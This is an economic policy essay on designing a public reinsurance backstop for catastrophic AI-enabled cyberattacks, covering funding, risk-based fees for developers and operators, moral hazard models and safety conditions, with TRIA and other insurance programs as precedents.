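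Because FDD's program would be voluntary, an insurer could also avoid the surcharge by staying out, then undercut competitors whose customers had to pay it after an attack. FDD suggests making participation compulsory once the government has paid out. That would work, but customers of the insurers forced to join at that point would help pay for protection those insurers never had. Requiring participation from the start would be fairer.

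### Is TRIA a subsidy?

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill to extend TRIA would increase both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The deficit falls in this estimate because it averages over many possible outcomes, including small and medium-sized attacks, after which the government collects $1.40 for every dollar it pays.

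Providing the cover still has a cost despite that average. A private reinsurer that could lose $60 billion in a bad year would charge for the risk even if it expected to break even over time, because it would need capital. Pool Re pays private reinsurers a little under 2% of the amount they cover. If the US government charged 1% of its maximum exposure of just under $80 billion, insurers would owe nearly $800 million a year. That is about a quarter of 1% of eligible premiums, so they could probably afford it.

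Low-risk policyholders also subsidize high-risk ones. An insurer with many offices in central Manhattan is much more likely to need federal money than one that covers farms in Iowa, but neither pays for it in advance, and the surcharge afterwards is a percentage of premiums rather than based on risk. The act lets the Treasury adjust surcharges for rural areas, city centers and different lines of insurance, so it could remove some of this subsidy. It could also increase the subsidy, because it must consider the effect on commercial rents in cities.

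Defenders of the program compare it with what the government would do without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls the state society's de facto insurer of last resort, since it cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. On this view, TRIA and Price-Anderson succeeded because a predictable backstop led private companies to accept more of the cost up front. This is a good argument for having a backstop, but it doesn't justify providing one for free, since a modest fee would preserve most of the benefit.

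Congress has shown little interest in a fee. In January 2026, the House committee voted 49 to 2 against the amendment to study one. Representative John Rose, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment, arguing that Congress had meant the program to be temporary. It would also have extended TRIA for five years instead of seven. According to *TRIA Update* (2026) from CREFC, a commercial real estate lenders' group that lobbied for the extension, the amendment would have cut the federal share of losses above deductibles to 75%, then by a point a year to 70%. It would have raised the loss trigger by $10 million a year to $250 million, and with inflation after that. Hermann takes the vote as a sign that limiting taxpayers' exposure is not a priority in the House.

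Cutting the federal share might not have saved taxpayers money. In the $100 billion attack, insurers would bear $40 billion if their deductibles totaled $25 billion.

| | Federal share of 80% | Federal share of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers bear | $40 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Government pays | $60 billion | $52.5 billion |
| Amount to recoup, with a $50 billion set sum | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
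| Surcharges | $14 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Net cost to government | $46 billion | $49 billion |

Each extra dollar that insurers bear reduces the government's payment by $1 but its mandatory surcharges by $1.40. The government would therefore need less cash at first but end up worse off, unless it used its discretion to recoup more. This helps explain why GAO found that the industry retention affects federal exposure more than the deductible or co-payment does. In an attack this size, raising the retention by $1 billion would bring in another $1.4 billion. The fee that Rose wanted to study would also have brought in money, even in years without an attack.

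### Who should pay for AI-enabled losses

If the $18 billion attack had been AI-enabled and a new backstop had paid for it on TRIA's terms, someone would still have to provide the $13.44 billion. The cost would vary greatly between groups. The table shows it spread over five years, assuming for illustration 10,000 operators and five developers.

| Who pays | What the cost is based on | Cost per year |
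|---|---|---|
| All commercial policyholders | $327 billion of premiums | 0.8% of premiums |
| Cyber policyholders | $9.46 billion of premiums | 28% of premiums |
| Operators | 10,000 operators | $269,000 each on average |
| Developers | Five developers | $538 million each |

**All commercial policyholders** could pay most easily. Charging a bakery for a hospital's poor security is not very fair, although the bakery benefits if the power comes back sooner. The bigger problem is that a flat surcharge has no effect on behavior, because a business pays the same percentage whether it fixes its software in a day or a year.

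A surcharge on cyber policyholders alone could shrink the market that the backstop was meant to support. They include many of the victims, who would face a 28% surcharge just as they were recovering. If customers who paid a quarter of the premiums dropped their cover, the surcharge for the rest would rise to 38%. The fairness argument for charging only policyholders is that they benefit more directly from a cyber backstop, but businesses that had never bought cyber insurance would pay nothing.

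**Operators** can reduce the risk because they decide how quickly to install fixes and whether to keep control equipment off the internet. Their neighbors also suffer if they get it wrong. A fee tied to their security could therefore help. But the average in the table doesn't show how widely operators differ in what they can afford. A big power company may be able to recover the money from its customers, while a small town's water system may have no spare money, especially if it was one of the victims. It makes more sense to charge operators before an attack, according to their size and risk, than afterwards.

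The backstop could charge developers, who profit from the models and can strengthen safeguards or delay a release. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation for AI harms can leave the public with the losses while the profits stay private. A charge would answer that objection. But developers might be short of money after a catastrophe, careful ones would pay for their competitors' failures, and foreign ones would probably pay nothing.

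No single group does well on all three tests, so a backstop could charge different groups before and after an attack. Developers and operators would pay risk-based fees in advance, and a small surcharge on all commercial policies would recover the rest afterwards. If the five developers paid $50 million a year each and the 10,000 operators paid an average of $25,000 each, the fund would collect $500 million a year. After ten years without a claim, it would have $5 billion, about half of the $9.6 billion that the government paid in the example, and the surcharge would be correspondingly smaller.

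### Fees set by asking experts

To charge developers by risk, someone must estimate that risk without a record of past catastrophes. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a government program that would estimate it by surveying experts, including the developers, and base each developer's fee on the answers.

The simplest fee is the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost. If experts thought one company's models had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of uninsured losses, the company would pay $100 million. If it improved its safeguards enough to halve the estimated chance, its fee would also halve. The company would pay before anything went wrong, so the fee would influence it even if it could never afford to cover the damage itself.

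Trout objects to the punitive damages Weil proposes partly because smaller accidents that reveal the danger of a larger one may be hard to find. A deliberate attack might cause a catastrophe with no serious warning beforehand.

Trout would encourage honest answers by scoring experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts choose "above 1%" but the group expected only 20% to, those who chose it score well. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

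This can reward experts for reporting what they believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate. If most of them share a mistaken assumption about how hard it is to attack a power grid, the fee will be wrong too. They may also disagree enormously, and raising the estimate from 0.1% to 1% would raise the fee from $100 million to $1 billion. There would be no claims against which to check either estimate.

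Developers would have a strong reason to answer the survey dishonestly, because the reward for a good score would be tiny compared with the fee. But they also know things about their models that outside experts don't, so the government could ask them for evidence and leave their probability estimates out of the calculation.

Misuse also makes fees hard to set, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on attackers and operators as well as on the model. If power companies fixed their software faster, every developer's fee should fall. If a foreign company released an equally capable open-weight model, the total risk would rise, but withdrawing a domestic model would then prevent fewer attacks. Ideally, each developer's fee would reflect the risk it adds, which is even harder to estimate than the total risk.

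Political pressure could also keep fees from matching the experts' estimates. Schernberg reports that the US flood insurance program has built up an enormous debt and that attempts to restore risk-based prices caused a political backlash. Schernberg recommends charging risk-based prices by default and giving separate, visible subsidies to those who cannot afford them. A few rich AI companies would need such help less than homeowners do, but they might lobby more effectively.

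Trout would return the fees to the industry as funding for safety research, through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the project gets no match. The scheme therefore favors research that several companies want, which is more likely to help them all.

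Money spent on research is not available to pay claims. That matters less for the most extreme risks Trout has in mind, including human extinction, after which there would be no one to compensate. But insurers would need the money within months of an attack on infrastructure. A backstop for such attacks would have to either keep most of the fees in reserve or spend them on research and rely on the surcharge to pay for losses.

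## How a backstop could weaken precautions

Operators can install software fixes sooner, insurers can inspect their customers, developers can strengthen their models' safeguards, and governments can set security rules. All of them may take fewer precautions if someone else will pay for a catastrophe, a problem economists call moral hazard. A different part of the backstop's design matters for each group.

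| Who might take less care | What they might do | Design feature responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Spend less on security | Public cover costs the same however good their security is |
| Insurers | Check customers less and concentrate their risks | Reinsurance is free in advance, and insurers bear little of the loss above their deductibles |
| Developers | Release riskier models | No one recovers the payments from a careless developer |
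| Governments | Put off security rules | The bill comes only after an attack |

A backstop pays insurers, so it affects operators through the price and amount of cover they can buy. Suppose a power company's insurer would recover 80% of a catastrophic claim from the government. Even if the insurer could measure the company's security perfectly, it would charge only for the 20% it expects to bear. Better security would earn the company a fifth of the discount it would get without the backstop.

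Insurers normally avoid selling too much cover to customers who could all have losses at once. TRIA weakens that restraint because insurers pay nothing upfront for its cover and, once past their deductible, bear only 20 cents of each further dollar of losses. Federal payments are also larger when losses are concentrated, as in the earlier example of three insurers.

A backstop for victims' policies pays developers nothing, but victims have less reason to sue once their insurers have paid them. If the law also stops insurers and the government from suing, the developer avoids the cost of a careless release. Developers may already spend too little on safety because, according to Trout, they are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, their safety research also benefits competitors, and each company would rather let the others protect their shared reputation.

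Governments might put off unpopular security rules if a backstop kept insurance cheap. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) proposed a federal reinsurer, US Re, to stabilize the financing of catastrophic losses on American homes while preserving the incentive to adapt. *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*, from the environmental group NRDC, raises a similar worry about climate risk, warning that a reinsurer that steadied prices without reducing the hazards could become a costly permanent backstop. A backstop could also make governments more willing to adopt security rules, since a finance ministry that will owe billions after an attack has a reason to want them. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

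### How much less a firm would spend

A simple model gives an idea of how strong the effect on operators could be. A firm chooses its yearly security spending, x, to minimize

x + p(x)b

where p(x) is the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and b is the loss the firm would bear. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that the total loss is 5,000 and

p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/10)

With no security spending, the chance of a catastrophic loss is 2% a year, and each $10 million of spending cuts that chance by 63%. The firm keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar. If b is at least 500, it therefore spends x = 10 ln(b/500), where b is the loss the firm itself would bear and both x and b are in millions of dollars.

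| Loss the firm bears (b) | Security spending | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23.0 | 0.2% | 33.0 |
| 3,000 | 17.9 | 0.33% | 34.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1% | 56.9 |
| 500 | 0 | 2% | 100.0 |

A firm that bears the whole loss spends $23.0 million on security, while one that bears $1 billion spends $6.9 million and has five times the yearly risk. The second firm saves $16.1 million, but the expected loss to everyone rises by $40 million.

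The model also fits a fully insured operator whose insurer adjusts the premium to the operator's security, with b as the share of the loss that the insurer bears. TRIA's 20% co-payment corresponds to the third row, once the insurer has met its deductible. The 10% co-payment that FDD gave as an example in 2025 corresponds to the last row, where the operator spends nothing. The numbers are invented, so a real operator might still spend something at 10%, but they show why a small co-payment may be a weak safeguard.

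A fee can restore the incentive. If the firm bears 1,000 and the government pays 4,000, the expected public payment is 4,000p(x). Suppose the government charges exactly that and recalculates the fee whenever the firm changes its spending. The firm then minimizes

x + 1,000p(x) + 4,000p(x) = x + 5,000p(x)

This is the same problem it faced when it bore the whole loss, so it again spends 23.0. Its fee is $8 million, compared with $40 million if it spent only 6.9.

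However, the government has to be able to see x, the firm's spending on precautions. If it can't, the fee is the same whatever the firm spends, and the firm goes back to spending $6.9 million. The firm could promise to spend $23.0 million, pay the $8 million fee, and then cut its spending, which would save it about $8 million a year and leave the government $32 million short on average. If the government expected this and charged $40 million, the firm's total cost would be $56.9 million instead of $33.0 million. Honest firms would therefore gain from a reliable way to prove how much they spend on precautions.

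In practice the government would see only part of x. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), which extends a standard model of security spending, identifies partly observable prevention as a key practical problem in cyber insurance. But a rough measure may be good enough. If the fee changed by only half as much as the true expected payment, the firm would act as if it bore 3,000 and would spend 17.9, making the total cost only $1.6 million above the minimum. This assumes that the measure is weak but not misleading, because a fee that rewarded paperwork would lead the firm to spend on paperwork instead of precautions.

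The model leaves out ordinary attacks, which a backstop would not cover. Suppose a firm would suffer a $100 million ransomware attack once every five years without precautions, and that its spending reduces this risk at the same rate as the catastrophic risk. A firm that bears $1 billion of the catastrophic loss would then spend $13.9 million, and the catastrophic risk would be 0.5% instead of 1%. The threat of ordinary attacks would therefore keep operators fairly careful about passwords and software fixes. It would do less to encourage precautions that matter mainly in a catastrophe, such as keeping spare transformers or training staff to run a water plant by hand.

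### Attackers who move on and attacks that spread

In the model, the firm's spending affects only its own risk, but in practice attackers can respond to that spending. The Society of Actuaries (2017) notes that terrorists are likely to plan around what they know of a target's vulnerability. Seven months before September 11, the CIA director told the Senate that terrorists were looking for "softer" targets because governments had strengthened security around official and military buildings (quoted in Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010, *Corporate Demand for Insurance*).

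Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that society can be better off with less protection when protecting one target diverts the attack to another. Suppose an attacker will hit the least protected of ten ports. Each port can protect itself by spending a little more than the others, so all ten keep raising their spending, and one of them is still attacked. Subsidized insurance gives the ports less reason to outspend one another. On this view, the drop in spending may look like moral hazard, but it reduces waste.

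The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied the opposite problem, in which one firm's weakness endangers others. An airline can search all its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't search them.

Two ports with connected computer networks could face the same difficulty. A successful attack costs a port $100 million, and protection costs $9.5 million a year. An unprotected port has a 10% chance of a break-in and, if its neighbor is also unprotected, a separate 10% chance that an attack spreads from the neighbor.

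| | Neighbor protected | Neighbor unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Port's yearly cost if it buys protection | $9.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Port's yearly cost if it does not | $10 million | $19 million |

Each port wants to protect itself only if the other does, though both would be better off protected. A subsidy that discourages protection does harm here. If the government paid 80% of each loss, protection would save a port at most $2 million a year, and neither would buy it. An insurer that covered both ports and bore their losses would have good reason to insist that both buy protection.

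The second case seems to fit shared software better. Attackers switch targets when they have time for only a few, so a gang that needs weeks to break into each port will look for the easiest. Malware that spreads by itself isn't limited in this way, and NotPetya damaged companies around the world that its makers had probably never considered. If an attacker can already reach every user of a shared program, one company fixing its copy also does little to make the others more attractive targets.

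AI could make displacement even less important. If a model does most of the work of adapting an attack to each port, attackers can try them all. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's argument is still relevant to a foreign government that wants to black out a large American city and doesn't much mind which one. Even then, the public might prefer that attackers move from a hospital to a furniture warehouse, so displacement is a poor reason to subsidize every operator.

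### What happened under TRIA

Trout and colleagues call TRIA a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has generated moral hazard. The evidence is only suggestive, and it concerns insurers. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, found that American insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism cover than in property cover, which they call "tentative evidence for moral hazard". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites the study as a comparison with programs in other developed countries, but the study compares two kinds of cover within the United States.

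*Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2011), the next version of the 2010 paper, used data on 1,808 large companies that were clients of the insurance broker Marsh in 2007. Of these, 1,064 had bought terrorism cover. The researchers had complete data for 628 of the buyers and could match 421 of them with their insurers, of which there were only 15.

They then tested whether insurers charged more per dollar of cover when a single customer's policy was large relative to the insurer's premiums. For property insurance they did, with a coefficient of 0.150 that was statistically significant at the 10% level. For terrorism insurance the coefficient was 0.053, which was not distinguishable from zero. Insurers seemed to mind concentration less when the government would share the loss than when they would bear it themselves.

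Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that insurers' duty to offer terrorism cover could also explain the result. An insurer that already has too much at stake in one district can't refuse terrorism cover to a customer there without also giving up that customer's property business. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because one significant coefficient and one insignificant one do not establish that the two differ. The data cover prices and policy limits, but not whether insurers inspected fewer buildings or owners hired fewer guards.

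Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006) found that the average American company paid less than half of what German companies paid for roughly comparable terrorism cover. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues report that British and French prices were at least as high as German ones, and they think the American cover was underpriced. A low price leaves insurers little room to reward customers for taking more care, but it does not prove that any customers took less.

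The same research suggests that the government could charge for a backstop without losing many customers. A 10% price rise led companies to buy about 2.4% less terrorism cover and 2.9% less property cover. In a later *Corporate Demand for Insurance* paper, Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2013) again found that demand for terrorism cover responded little to price. However, the 2.4% figure is for large companies that had already decided to buy cover. A small water utility choosing whether to buy its first cyber policy may be much more sensitive to price.

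### Does insurance make customers more careful?

A backstop can weaken insurers' checks on customers only if insurers already make them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) argued in 2026 that cyber insurance was failing to improve security. Insurers still rely mainly on what customers report about themselves, and they rarely use the claims process to enforce customers' security promises, for fear of losing business or losing in court. However, FDD also reports that security chiefs find insurers' questions useful for winning support from their boards. In 2025, it credited underwriting with having "marginally improved cyber hygiene".

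Trout is more optimistic. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have broadly agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. The two accounts may partly describe different precautions. An insurer can see from outside that a web server is missing a security update, but not whether a power company could restart its grid without its main control system.

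Neither account compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so it is hard to tell how much insurance has reduced successful attacks. If insurers' checks achieve little now, a backstop that weakened them would do little harm. But the newer monitoring costs money, and insurers have less reason to pay for it if the government will bear most of a catastrophic loss.

Flood insurance gives a more encouraging comparison. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that quirks of human psychology have kept homeowners from becoming careless, even though the US flood program's trouble with risk-based pricing gives them less reason to take precautions. It cites research on German and American households. One possible reason is that anxious people tend both to buy insurance and to protect their homes, while overconfident people tend to do neither. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that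 many people in flood-prone areas turn down even subsidized insurance.

This offers limited reassurance about a cyber backstop. If cautious people are more likely to buy insurance, insured homes may look well protected even though insurance has made their owners somewhat less careful. Companies also buy insurance differently from homeowners. An earlier study that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite found that homeowners cut their catastrophe cover by about 19% when its price rose by 10%, eight times the reduction among large companies buying terrorism cover. A company with a risk manager and a security budget may act more like the firm in the model than a homeowner does.

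### Firms that could not pay anyway

The model's best case, in which the firm bears the whole $5 billion, may be unrealistic. Suppose most of the loss falls on other people and the firm has only $1 billion of assets. It can't lose more than that, so without any backstop it already acts as if b were 1,000 and spends 6.9. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the government promised to pay the victims the other $4 billion, they would be compensated and the firm would be no more careless than before.

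*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports strong evidence of this problem in studies of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. A backstop could therefore make some firms more careful. Suppose insurers will cover a firm's $5 billion liability only if the government takes $2 billion of it. If the law requires the firm to buy this cover and the premium depends on its security, the firm acts as if it bore $3 billion of the liability and raises its spending on precautions from $6.9 million to $17.9 million. It would not buy the cover voluntarily, because the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

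When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners may lose more than its current assets, since they also lose its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing those profits makes firms more careful when accidents are the main threat to their survival. But if poor profits are the main threat, firms in the model take even less care than their limited assets alone would suggest. An AI startup that is quickly spending its investors' money is closer to the second case than a regulated electricity company is.

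Trout's writings differ in emphasis on whether the largest AI developers could pay. The 2025 paper finds little evidence that major developers are judgment-proof, while Trout's 2026 article warns that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investors' confidence, would make them so. Both can be true, because Google could probably pay for a $20 billion blackout, but a company that depends on raising new money might fail just as the claims arrived. Inability to pay is therefore a good argument for a backstop for small operators, but giving a rich company free public cover would remove an effective incentive to take precautions.

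### Comparing a backstop with a bailout

Governments often rescue victims and companies even when they have promised nothing, as Britain did with its loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover. The expectation of a rescue creates its own moral hazard, sometimes called charity hazard. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some companies went without terrorism cover because they had seen the US government rescue airlines and banks, though the researchers could not test this with their data.

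A fair analysis therefore compares the backstop with an unplanned bailout rather than with no help. Suppose the firm in the model expects a 75% chance that the government would pay 4,000 of its loss. The firm would then expect to bear 2,000 on average.

| What the firm expects | Average loss it bears, including any fee tied to risk | Security spending | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5,000 | 23.0 | 0.2% |
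| A 75% chance of a bailout | 2,000 | 13.9 | 0.5% |
| A free backstop that always pays | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1% |
| The same backstop, with a fee that tracks risk | 5,000 | 23.0 | 0.2% |

The bailout argument supports a backstop that charges for risk more strongly than it supports a free one. A free backstop makes a likely rescue certain and, in this example, doubles the risk. It would still pay faster than an improvised rescue, and it could require deductibles that a government might not impose in a crisis. If firms are already certain of a bailout on the same terms, a free backstop does not make them less careful.

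According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, concern about charity hazard was the reason the government phased out its original indemnity under the Price-Anderson Act and had reactor owners share more of the losses among themselves.

### Suing developers after paying the victims

When an insurer pays a claim, it can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If a backstop preserves that right and gives the government a share of what insurers recover, victims can get their money quickly while a careless developer still expects to pay.

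The incentive this preserves depends on how often the suits succeed. Suppose a developer's safety spending reduces the chance of a $5 billion attack just as the firm's spending did in the model. Suppose also that investigators can trace 40% of attacks to the developer's AI model, and insurers can prove carelessness in half of those cases. The developer then expects to pay for 20% of the loss.

| Rule for recovery suits | Average cost to the developer per attack | Safety spending | Yearly risk |
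|---|---|---|---|
| No suits allowed | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Insurers must prove carelessness | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1% |
| Developer pays for every traced attack | 2,000 | 13.9 | 0.5% |
| Developer pays 2.5 times the loss for every traced attack | 5,000 | 23.0 | 0.2% |

The table treats the chance of winning a lawsuit against a developer as fixed. In practice, a developer that took more care would be harder to sue successfully, which would strengthen its incentive under the second rule. The last two rules resemble proposals in the literature. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends liability without proof of fault for some AI harms and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that no one can insure. But the last rule would require a developer to find $12.5 billion after an attack, so inability to pay would again be a problem.

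Insurers also need a reason to sue. Suppose a case would cost $50 million and has a 20% chance of recovering $1 billion, so it is worth $200 million on average. If the insurer pays all the legal costs and must pass 80% of any recovery to the government, its share is worth only $40 million on average, and it will not sue. The government should therefore pay its share of the legal costs or be able to bring the case itself.

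*Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Talley, 2006) gives a reason for caution about using lawsuits at all. It models the choices of terrorists, targets and other victims when the courts cannot reach the attackers. Liability rules that produced the right precautions often required unlikely defendants to pay unlikely plaintiffs, which would be hard to do under existing law. Lakdawalla and Talley prefer a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets, with direct compensation for victims. But their model has no supplier of the attackers' tools, so the result is a stronger argument against suing a power company that attackers shut down than against suing an AI developer.

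Lawsuits can also make it harder to learn from an attack. Trout describes cyber insurers providing lawyers who stop forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. A developer facing a multibillion-dollar recovery suit would have the same reason to keep its investigators quiet. Trout proposes requiring disclosure by law, so that hiding an incident is no longer an easy way to avoid paying for it.

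Recovery suits would not reach most foreign developers of open-weight models. But these developers do not currently expect to pay for attacks, so a backstop would hardly make them less careful.

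## Using the backstop to require safety measures

A government that reinsures catastrophic losses can require safety precautions as a condition. If an operator, insurer or developer does not take them, the government can refuse to reinsure a policy, charge more to reinsure it, or take back some of what it paid. Trout sees this as an advantage over an improvised rescue, because a government that promises help in advance can require precautions in return.

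The threat of refusing cover works best when a business can't operate without insurance. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. A hospital or water utility can stay open without cyber insurance, so the same threat would have less effect on it unless its lenders or regulators demanded cover.

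### What the program could require

| Group | Possible conditions | How to check | What the program could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Keep control equipment off the internet, install fixes on time, practice recovering from an attack | Scans, inspections and drills | Reinsurance of their policies, or a lower price for it |
| Insurers | Make minimum checks on customers, share data on claims | Reviews of their files | Payment of their claims |
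| Developers | Test models for misuse, limit dangerous cyber abilities to vetted users, protect model weights from theft, report incidents | Outside testers with access to models and records | Lower fees, or a limit on what they owe after an attack |

Insurers are the easiest to hold to safety requirements because the program pays them directly. Under TRIA, insurers already cannot be reimbursed unless they have told customers about the program's cap. But TRIA requires almost nothing on security, and an insurer gets the same payment whether or not it inspected the building or network it covered. Congress could add a security condition and enforce it the same way, by withholding reimbursement.

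Developers are the hardest group to hold to safety requirements because a backstop for victims' policies pays them nothing, so it has to offer them something else. One possible model is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS cites as a precedent for AI. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security vets antiterrorism technology, and sellers of approved products get protection from lawsuits. A backstop could similarly limit how much insurers and the government may recover from a developer whose safeguards had passed outside tests.

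One weakness of the comparison is that an AI model may have found the flaw that the attackers used, whereas a baggage scanner that misses a bomb did not help anyone build it. A limit on lawsuits is also worth little to a developer that does not expect to lose any. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, similarly argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it.

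### From rule to penalty

GAO concluded in 2022 that any federal insurance program for cyberattacks should include specific cybersecurity requirements. It did not list them.

Choosing the requirements is difficult because many familiar precautions are aimed at ordinary crime. According to a 2025 report by the research organization RAND, cited by Schernberg, most security measures, such as multi-factor authentication, probably do more against frequent small losses than against catastrophes. A program that pays only for catastrophes might therefore do better to require preparations for recovery.

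Suppose the backstop program requires power companies to show once a year that they can restart their control systems from offline backups within 24 hours. An outside engineer watches the drill and writes a report. The program reinsures a company's policy only after the insurer sends it a passing report. The drill costs the company $500,000 a year more than it saves the company itself.

Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and that if one happens, the program would pay $800 million of the company's claim. This reinsurance is worth $4 million a year on average, and the program charges $1 million for it. The insurer passes both the benefit and the charge on to the company.

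| Penalty for skipping or faking the drill | Average cost to the company per year | Is it worth doing the drill? |
|---|---|---|
| It loses a 10% discount on the program's charge | $100,000 | No |
| The program pays $200 million less after an attack | $1 million | Yes |
| The program takes back $100 million after an attack, but has only a 50% chance of discovering a faked drill | $250,000 | No |
| The program refuses to reinsure the policy | $3 million | Yes |
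| The program refuses, but the company expects a 75% chance of a rescue worth the same amount | Nothing | No |

In the last row, the company gives up cover worth $4 million a year, but it saves the $1 million charge and expects a rescue worth $3 million a year on average. The strongest penalty in the table therefore becomes the weakest if the company expects the government to rescue it anyway.

A company may also pass the drill without being ready for an attack. It might practice on a small test network, with its best engineers, on a date it chose months in advance. An engineer picked and paid by the company might overlook problems. A month later the company might install new control software that doesn't work with the backups. Unannounced drills, run by engineers the program assigns, would help with some of this. But in the grid attack described earlier, the attackers burned out transformers,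 which no backup can restore.

If investigators discover after a blackout that the company faked its drill, it would be more practical for the program to pay for the repairs first and recover the money from the company over several years than to refuse payment. Without the payment, the company may not be able to afford repairs, and the power may stay off longer. Utility regulators would have to stop the company from passing the repayments on to its customers. The program should cover the policies of the restaurants and factories that lost power in any case, because they did nothing wrong.

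### What existing programs have achieved

In 2022, Pool Re began offering businesses 10% off their premiums for three years if they adopt security measures recommended by its self-assessment tool. A business with a premium of £10,000 a year saves £3,000 in total, which might pay for staff training but not for much building work. Schernberg compared 14 public-private insurance programs and found little solid evidence on how well such incentives work.

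Discounts in the US flood insurance program can be small compared with the cost of the precaution. In Schernberg's example, a homeowner spends $60,000 to raise a house above flood level, receives a $30,000 grant and saves $1,000 a year on insurance. Recovering the remaining $30,000 takes 30 years, longer than most people own a house. California's earthquake insurer has had more success with cheaper work. It offers lower premiums to owners who strengthen older houses, along with grants of about $3,000 that typically cover 50–75% of the cost. Owners have strengthened more than 23,000 homes this way. A small water utility may need a grant for backup equipment more than a discount on insurance it can barely afford.

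The flood program also puts pressure on whole towns. Since 1968, residents have been able to buy its insurance only if their town enforces minimum building rules on flood-prone land. Towns that go further earn discounts for their residents, and these towns now account for 65% of the program's policies. Their flood losses can be 20–30% lower than elsewhere, although towns that volunteer may have been more careful to begin with. More than half of them have reached only the two lowest levels of improvement. Schernberg concludes that the minimum standard can end up being the most that towns do.

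A cyber program could copy this by reinsuring water utilities only in states that enforce a minimum security code. Inspecting 50 state codes is much easier than inspecting thousands of utilities. But even a careful utility would lose its cover if its state did not enforce a code. France has a milder version, in which property owners face higher deductibles if their town has no approved plan for natural hazards. The French state reinsurer estimates that these plans, which restrict building in dangerous places, have prevented €11 of damage for every euro spent.

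Nuclear insurers make the most thorough checks. American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on staff who regularly inspect each plant and give it an engineering rating that affects its premium. No competitor sells the same compulsory cover, so a plant can't switch to a less demanding insurer. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at American reactors. But federal regulators also inspect reactors and can shut them down, so it is hard to know how much the insurers contributed.

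Britain's experience with cybersecurity certificates is encouraging but hard to interpret for the same reason. The government requires some of its suppliers to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers basic precautions. According to government figures that Schernberg cites, businesses that adopt it are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Some of that difference probably arises because better-run companies are more likely to get certified.

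### Can insurers judge AI safety?

A backstop could leave insurers to decide which precautions to require, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommends. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect this to work badly for AI because it worked badly for cybersecurity. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. The market grew, but most insurers came to base prices on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

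*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a second article by Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), gives several reasons. Insurers rely on questionnaires, which may record that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so well. Brokers and customers push for light checks, and an insurer that insists on thorough ones may lose business. Insurers also lack good evidence on which safeguards work. Even their own claims files may not show which safeguards a victim had, because fear of lawsuits discourages writing this down.

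A public reinsurer could remove one of these obstacles by requiring every insurer to make the same checks, so that none would lose customers by being strict. Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers could have done this for cyber insurance. In their view, common minimum requirements would have spread multi-factor authentication sooner and reduced the surge of ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021.

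Trout accepts that premiums may not reflect each AI developer's precautions, but argues that even crude premiums would help. If a developer's premium rises with the number of people who use its models, the developer has to consider future disasters each time it expands. That may slow a reckless race for customers. This premium would not reward better safeguards, though, because two developers with the same number of users would pay the same.

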